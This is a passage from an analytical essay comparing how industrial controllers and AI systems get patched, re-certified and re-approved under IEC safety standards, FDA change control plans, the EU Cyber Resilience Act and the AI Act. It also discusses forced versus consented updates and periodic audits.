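Some of the omissions make the result too optimistic. Some flaws have no patch, so the owner couldn't fix them at the next outage. If attackers were already using a flaw 90 days before disclosure, a system updated every two weeks would have been exposed for an average of 97 days, and one updated every three years for about 638. The calculation also assumes that the waterworks uses every outage to install the fix. Most of the PLC owners in the tracking study apparently never installed one. Without the fix, a PLC with five years of service left would be exposed for about 1,800 days.

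Other omissions make it too pessimistic. Many flaws never get a public exploit, and among those that do, half take more than 24 days, perhaps much longer in some cases. A PLC that no attacker can reach may go unharmed for all 524 days. The result is best used to compare update schedules for the same device, and it can't give the probability of an attack.

It also leaves out drift and faulty notes. If the chlorine sensor reads a little higher every year, there is no disclosure date to start counting from, and updating the software every fortnight won't help unless someone also checks the sensor.

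## What re-approval costs and who may make the change

Rules and contracts could account for many of those 524 days. Even with a fix ready and the pump stopped, the waterworks might have to wait for a new safety certificate, or for the only contractor its service agreement allows to modify the device. If rules and contracts are the main reason controllers stay unchanged, AI settings could stay unchanged too, however easy they are to edit.

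### Changing a certified safety controller

The waterworks' cut-off for high chlorine runs on a separate controller from the PLC that doses the chlorine. Makers usually get such controllers certified under IEC 61508, the main international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems. The standard grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4. At level 2, a cut-off that is seldom needed should fail fewer than 1 in 100 times that it is needed.

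Suppose the safety controller has the same flaw as the 2008 PLC and crashes when it receives an overlong message. A programmer at the manufacturer adds a length check. Before releasing the new firmware, the manufacturer must do an impact analysis to identify the hazards and the parts of the software that the change could affect. The analysis determines the development step at which work must restart. If the change affects only one module's code, work restarts at coding. If it affects the design, the manufacturer revises the design and repeats every later step. The manufacturer retests the changed module, then the modules that depend on it. At the higher safety levels, it also revalidates the complete system or runs regression tests on it.

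A check on message length can affect safety because it takes time to run. If the cut-off has to close a valve within half a second of a high reading, the manufacturer has to show that the cut-off still meets that limit while the network floods the controller with messages. The check might also reject a long but legitimate message from a chlorine sensor.

The certificate applies to particular firmware versions. Until the repaired version is certified, the owner has to choose between certified firmware with a known flaw and repaired firmware without a certificate. In aDolus' *The Wretched State of OT Firmware Patching*, a 2023 blog post, Eric Byres writes that certification is expensive, so manufacturers often don't seek it for every version. Owners may therefore have to skip patches until the next certified version.

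But Byres doesn't think this excuses most of the old firmware in use. aDolus studied PLCs belonging to Microsoft customers and found that 60 percent ran versions with at least eight exploitable flaws, although updates had been available for over ten years. Waiting for the next certified version might take a year or two, which can hardly explain a delay that long, and many ordinary PLCs have no safety certificate to lose. Byres blames a reluctance to touch working equipment, lack of awareness, and procrastination. aDolus sells firmware analysis, so it benefits from drawing attention to the problem, but Dodson and colleagues also found that hardly any PLCs got updates.

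### How the supplier and the owner share the work

A different standard, IEC 62443-2-3, first published as a technical report in 2015, divides the work of security patching between the supplier of a control system and the plant that owns it. The supplier tracks patches for its products and for other companies' software inside them, such as Windows. It tests each patch for compatibility and tells owners which ones it has approved. The owner keeps an inventory of its devices, tests approved patches on its own configuration, decides which to authorise, and installs those.

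The report also defines a status for each stage, so the supplier can list a patch as approved while the owner lists it as not authorised. The owner therefore makes the final decision and has to do much of the work. A plant that expects its supplier to do everything, as the logistics company did, may never do its own share. Schraven found that the company had written standards into its policies without expertise in them and had poor central control over its suppliers. The report is only guidance unless a contract or regulator makes it binding.

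### Getting future changes approved in advance

Since December 2022, US law has allowed a medical device manufacturer to include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the FDA. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new submission.

In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers of AI devices to describe each change they expect to make. It also asks for a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model if necessary, testing the new version and releasing it. The protocol includes the results the new version has to achieve. Manufacturers also assess the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The changes have to keep the device within its intended use.

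#### A changed alarm threshold

Suppose a hospital uses software that scores each patient's risk of sudden deterioration from 0 to 1 and alerts a nurse when the score reaches 0.70. The manufacturer learns that the software misses too many patients and wants to lower the threshold. Its plan allows any threshold from 0.50 to 0.80, provided that on a new set of patient records the software catches at least 85 percent of deteriorating patients and raises false alarms for no more than 15 percent of the others. The manufacturer tests two lower thresholds on 2,000 records. All these numbers are invented.

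| Threshold | Deteriorating patients caught | Other patients with a false alarm | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 170 of 200 (85%) | 180 of 1,800 (10%) | Current version |
| 0.60 | 184 of 200 (92%) | 252 of 1,800 (14%) | The manufacturer can release it |
| 0.50 | 192 of 200 (96%) | 396 of 1,800 (22%) | Too many false alarms |

The manufacturer can move to 0.60 as soon as it has followed the rest of the protocol. It can't use the plan to move to 0.50, because the test result at that threshold is outside the permitted range, even though the threshold itself is allowed. If the FDA had authorised the software only for adults and the manufacturer wanted to use it on children, the plan wouldn't cover that change at any threshold.

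Without a plan, the manufacturer would have to decide whether moving to 0.60 could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. It probably could, since the threshold determines which patients get a nurse's attention. The manufacturer would then need FDA clearance before releasing the new version, even if it had run the same test. Meanwhile, the software would keep missing 30 of every 200 deteriorating patients instead of 16.

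Even more simply, the hospital could make this change itself if the FDA had authorised the software with a threshold that hospitals could adjust within a tested range.

A plan covers only the changes the manufacturer foresaw, and a change to a threshold is easy to foresee and test. Most AI devices authorised in 2024 had no plan.

### Support periods under the Cyber Resilience Act

Products also go unpatched when there is no fix to install, a problem the EU's Cyber Resilience Act addresses for hardware and software. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

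From then on, a manufacturer has to handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates throughout a support period, which the European Union (2024) set at five years or more unless the product will be in use for less time. The period should reflect how long the product is likely to be in use, so a PLC that typically runs for 15 years should get much more than the minimum. Linklaters, a law firm, reports that the Commission's draft guidance made a similar point. If a manufacturer nevertheless supported such a PLC for only five years, the PLC would go without guaranteed updates for two thirds of its life. The Commission can set longer minimums for types of product whose support periods prove inadequate.

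The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act doesn't force plants to install updates. Products should generally be able to install security updates automatically, with a way for users to opt out, but there is an exception for industrial environments where an automatic update could interfere with operations. The manufacturer still has to tell the plant about vulnerabilities and provide updates without delay. Where technically feasible, it should also provide security updates separately from new features, so that owners can fix a vulnerability without having to accept and test other changes.

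According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer may fix only the latest version if users can move to it free of charge and without extra costs for adjusting their hardware and software. A waterworks might get the new version free but still have to pay a contractor to test it. If testing doesn't count as one of those extra costs, the manufacturer could fix only the new version even if the waterworks can't afford to install it.

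A manufacturer that substantially modifies a product may have to assess it again. Security fixes normally don't count as substantial modifications, but new features can. The European Union's example is a new input element in an application, which gives attackers another place to attack. Shipping the feature with a security update doesn't change whether it counts. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed the European Commission's final guidance of July 2026, partly because it lowers the risk that routine security fixes will lead to disproportionate compliance work.

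The act does little for the waterworks' 2008 PLC. According to Linklaters, it covers products already on the market before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities, however, also applies to older products that haven't been modified.

### Planned and unplanned changes under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies stricter rules to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in supplying water. Before selling such a system, the provider has to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the act's requirements, such as those for accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

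These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. For uses listed in the act, including water supply, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027.

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a substantial modification will require a new assessment under Article 43(4) (European Commission, *Article 43*). For systems that continue to learn after sale, the article exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment. This exemption resembles the FDA's plan, but most of the models discussed so far don't learn between updates, so they don't qualify.

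Frozen systems can probably benefit from planning too. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that the act defines a substantial modification as a change that was "not foreseen or planned" in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider that documents and assesses a range of alarm thresholds at the start should therefore be able to move within that range later without a new assessment. Without that planning, the provider has to work out whether the change affects compliance.

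It can be difficult to tell whether a change to a safety setting is a substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that official guidance should list the kinds of change that may alter a system's risks, including reconfigured filters, replaced guardrails and new safety thresholds. In one of the paper's examples, a retailer's HR department uses a control the vendor provides to lower the score that job applicants need for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may have changed, and it is unclear whether the modification is substantial. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines. Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, though Schnurr alone is responsible for its views.

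A new assessment may involve less work than the term suggests. For most of the uses listed in the act, including water supply, the provider does the assessment itself. Schnurr also cites the EU's general guide to product rules, which says a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. This helps most when the provider can tell which aspects are unaffected, which is often possible after changing a numerical threshold but often not after retraining a model.

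The waterworks' adviser might not be high-risk. Since July, the act's high-risk category has excluded systems used only for user assistance unrelated to safety, unless their failure would endanger health. An adviser that only finds pages in the pump manual is probably excluded, but one that suggests chlorine doses may not be.

### A reason to leave old systems alone

Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system that was on the market before the Act's duties begin is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. The July amendment clarified that this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold or put into service one unit before the date can keep selling identical ones.

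Suppose a company sells its first AI chlorine alarm in November 2027. It could still sell the same alarm in 2032 without a conformity assessment. A competitor whose first sale is in January 2028 would need one from the start. If the first company redesigned its alarm in 2030 to make it more accurate, it would have to meet all the requirements it had avoided until then. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, interprets the rule the same way.

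The company therefore has a financial reason to postpone the redesign, even if the new alarm would be safer, but less reason to postpone a small repair. An explanatory passage in the original act treats a "significant change" as essentially the same as a substantial modification, so a fix that doesn't affect compliance or purpose shouldn't end the exemption. But the older alarm never had an initial conformity assessment, so it has no documented list of planned changes. The company would have to judge whether each change is significant, and a cautious lawyer might advise it not to make any.

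Despite the exemption, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not anyone has changed the system. This rule might cover a municipal waterworks but probably not a private one. The requirements for AI in machinery, including many industrial robots, will come from separate machinery rules, which the Commission must have in place by 2 August 2028.

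The Cyber Resilience Act exempts older products, a common way to avoid imposing new costs on people who followed the rules in force at the time. Neither date has arrived, so nobody can yet measure whether manufacturers delay improvements to keep their exemptions.

### What is known about the cost

Public evidence on the cost of re-approval is mostly scattered figures. Byres reports that in 2006 the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca estimated that safe patching took 34 working days from the release of a patch to its installation on the most critical OT device. In the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA charged a standard fee of $24,335 to review an application for clearance, the usual route for a medical device similar to one already on the market. The manufacturer also pays for its own testing. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that verification would cost €3,000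 to €7,500 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, or 2 to 4 percent of its value.

The first figure is 20 years old, the second covers only a fee, and the third is a forecast made before the law was final. None gives the cost of re-approving a single changed AI setting, so we can't tell from them whether cost keeps people from changing such settings.

How people pay for approval may matter as much as the amount. Suppose re-approving the adviser costs the waterworks €20,000 each time, however many changes it includes, and the adviser needs four fixes a year. Approving each fix separately would cost €80,000. Saving them up for one annual approval would cost €20,000, but fixes that arrived evenly through the year would wait about six months on average. The waterworks would then be updating the adviser on the schedule of a machine that stops once a year, even though it can edit the software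 at any time.

A plan approved in advance makes each later change cost less, so providers have less reason to save changes up. But it costs more at the start, because someone has to test the whole range of permitted settings. Schnurr describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice for the provider. A broad assessment is worth paying for if a company expects to change a filter every month, but not if it hopes never to touch the product again.

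### Who holds the right to update

| System | Who can write a fix | Who decides whether to install it |
|---|---|---|
| PLC | For firmware, its manufacturer | The plant's owner, sometimes with a contractor's agreement |
| Hosted model | Its provider | Usually the provider, though some customers can keep an old version until it retires |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Anyone with the skills | Whoever runs the copy |

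Someone with the right to install a fix may be unable to produce one. The owner of a PLC can refuse new firmware but can't write it. Whoever runs an open-weight model can change anything, including the weights, but may have no staff who know how. The customer of a hosted model has less control than either, but receives fixes with the least effort.

Under the AI Act, according to Schnurr, a customer or contractor that substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. If the waterworks' contractor expanded the chlorine alarm to control the dosing pump, the contractor could become legally responsible for the whole product. The amended act requires the original provider to help the new one by supplying documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access, unless the original provider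 clearly specified that its system was not to become a high-risk one.

It seems fair to require the company that makes a risky change to show that the result is safe. But this requirement may discourage an owner from making a useful change when it is unclear whether the change is substantial. The contractor could ask the original provider to make the change instead, if that company still exists and supports the product.

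### Customer consent or forced updates

The best argument for letting customers refuse updates is that they know things about their systems that the supplier doesn't. Schnurr imagines a hospital with AI systems from four vendors. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward and uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm. The first vendor recalibrates its model under a plan declared in advance, and its estimates improve for elderly patients. But the ward system's vendor validated it with the old estimates, so its alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. Only the hospital can see both systems, and if it could postpone the update, it could test them together first.

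Refusing updates also protects customers from a supplier's mistakes. A plant that waits a week after each release will avoid a faulty file like the one CrowdStrike sent out in 2024, as long as other customers have installed it first. An operator who doesn't know that the adviser's behaviour changed overnight may misjudge its answers, so there is a case for giving notice even where customers have no right to refuse.

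The case for forced updates is that the customer doesn't bear all the risk. If the waterworks skips a fix to save €20,000, the people who drink the water may suffer from a decision they had no say in. Most PLC owners had the right to refuse new firmware, but few used that right to test it carefully, and most simply never installed it. With forced updates, the public's protection no longer depends on whether each owner is attentive.

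Governments have started to require some updates. CISA's directive sets patching deadlines for US federal agencies, although the agencies still install the patches themselves. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has required reasonable safeguards from providers of AI systems that could foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. These safeguards must include ways to correct reported misuse, and the exemption for older high-risk systems doesn't apply to them. Where a provider no longer controls the copies, as with an open-weight release, the corrections it has to make depend on what is reasonable for that kind of release, and the rule can't require the people running those copies to install a better filter.

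It may help to have different rules for different kinds of changes. A provider could impose an urgent filter immediately, since the filter can only block answers, but give customers 60 days to test a new model. Blocking an answer could still do harm if the operator needs it during an emergency, so the provider would need a way to restore the old filter for a customer who reports a problem, and the waterworks would need a procedure that works without the adviser. The customer's consent seems more important for anything that directly controls equipment, because an update at the wrong moment could cause an accident.

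### Testing a system that hasn't changed

All the rules described so far require action when a system changes or someone finds a flaw. Drift can make a system less safe without either event, so it matters whether any rule requires a new evaluation just because time has passed.

Industrial safety engineers already do something like this with proof tests. At the waterworks, staff would feed the safety controller a false high reading at fixed intervals and check that the valve closes. If dangerous hidden faults occur at a constant low rate λ and staff test the system every *T* hours, the average probability that it will fail when needed is approximately

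$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

because a hidden fault has been there for half the interval on average. Suppose λ is one fault per million hours. With a yearly test (8,760 hours), the probability is about 0.0044, which is within the limit of 0.01 for level 2. With a test every three years, it is about 0.013, and the cut-off no longer meets level 2. Nobody has modified it, but it has lost part of its safety case because nobody has tested it often enough.

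A proof test finds equipment that has stopped working as designed. It doesn't show whether the design still suits the plant. For example, it could find a stuck valve but not an alarm limit that became too low when the waterworks switched to river water. The AI equivalent, repeating the original approval test, would have the same weakness.

The AI Act has a closer equivalent, but it applies to few systems. When an outside body certifies a high-risk system, Article 44 limits the certificate to four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the provider needs a re-assessment to extend it. The July amendment left this rule in place. The rule doesn't apply to AI for water supply, because providers assess those systems themselves and receive no certificate. Where it does apply, an expired certificate mainly affects the provider's ability to keep selling the system, not the units customers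 already use.

Providers of high-risk systems will also have to monitor them after sale. The Commission has to publish guidance on this by 2 September 2027, including a voluntary template for a monitoring plan. Monitoring could catch drift sooner than a test every four years, but the requirement to monitor doesn't oblige anyone to repeat the original evaluation on a fixed date. FDA clearances don't expire either, and the joint guidance from CISA and its partners sets no interval for validation.

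Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that developers still evaluate AI mainly before deployment and that audits should continue throughout a system's life. They propose treating an audit as a statistical problem, in which the auditor estimates the risk that a system in use is breaking a defined limit. They concede that such limits are often missing for safety. Many researchers assume they will recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it.

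Even a precise measure can be the wrong one, or at least disputed. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in its false positive rates. Using the same data, the developer replied that the software was fair by another measure, whether its scores were equally well calibrated for each group. An annual audit could have passed or failed COMPAS every year, depending on which measure the contract named.

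The waterworks could avoid some of this difficulty because its system has a narrow purpose. The contract could require a test of the adviser every January, using the current chlorine limits, recent attacks and questions operators had asked during the past year. It could also set a limit on wrong answers and specify who pays for the repair if the adviser exceeds it.
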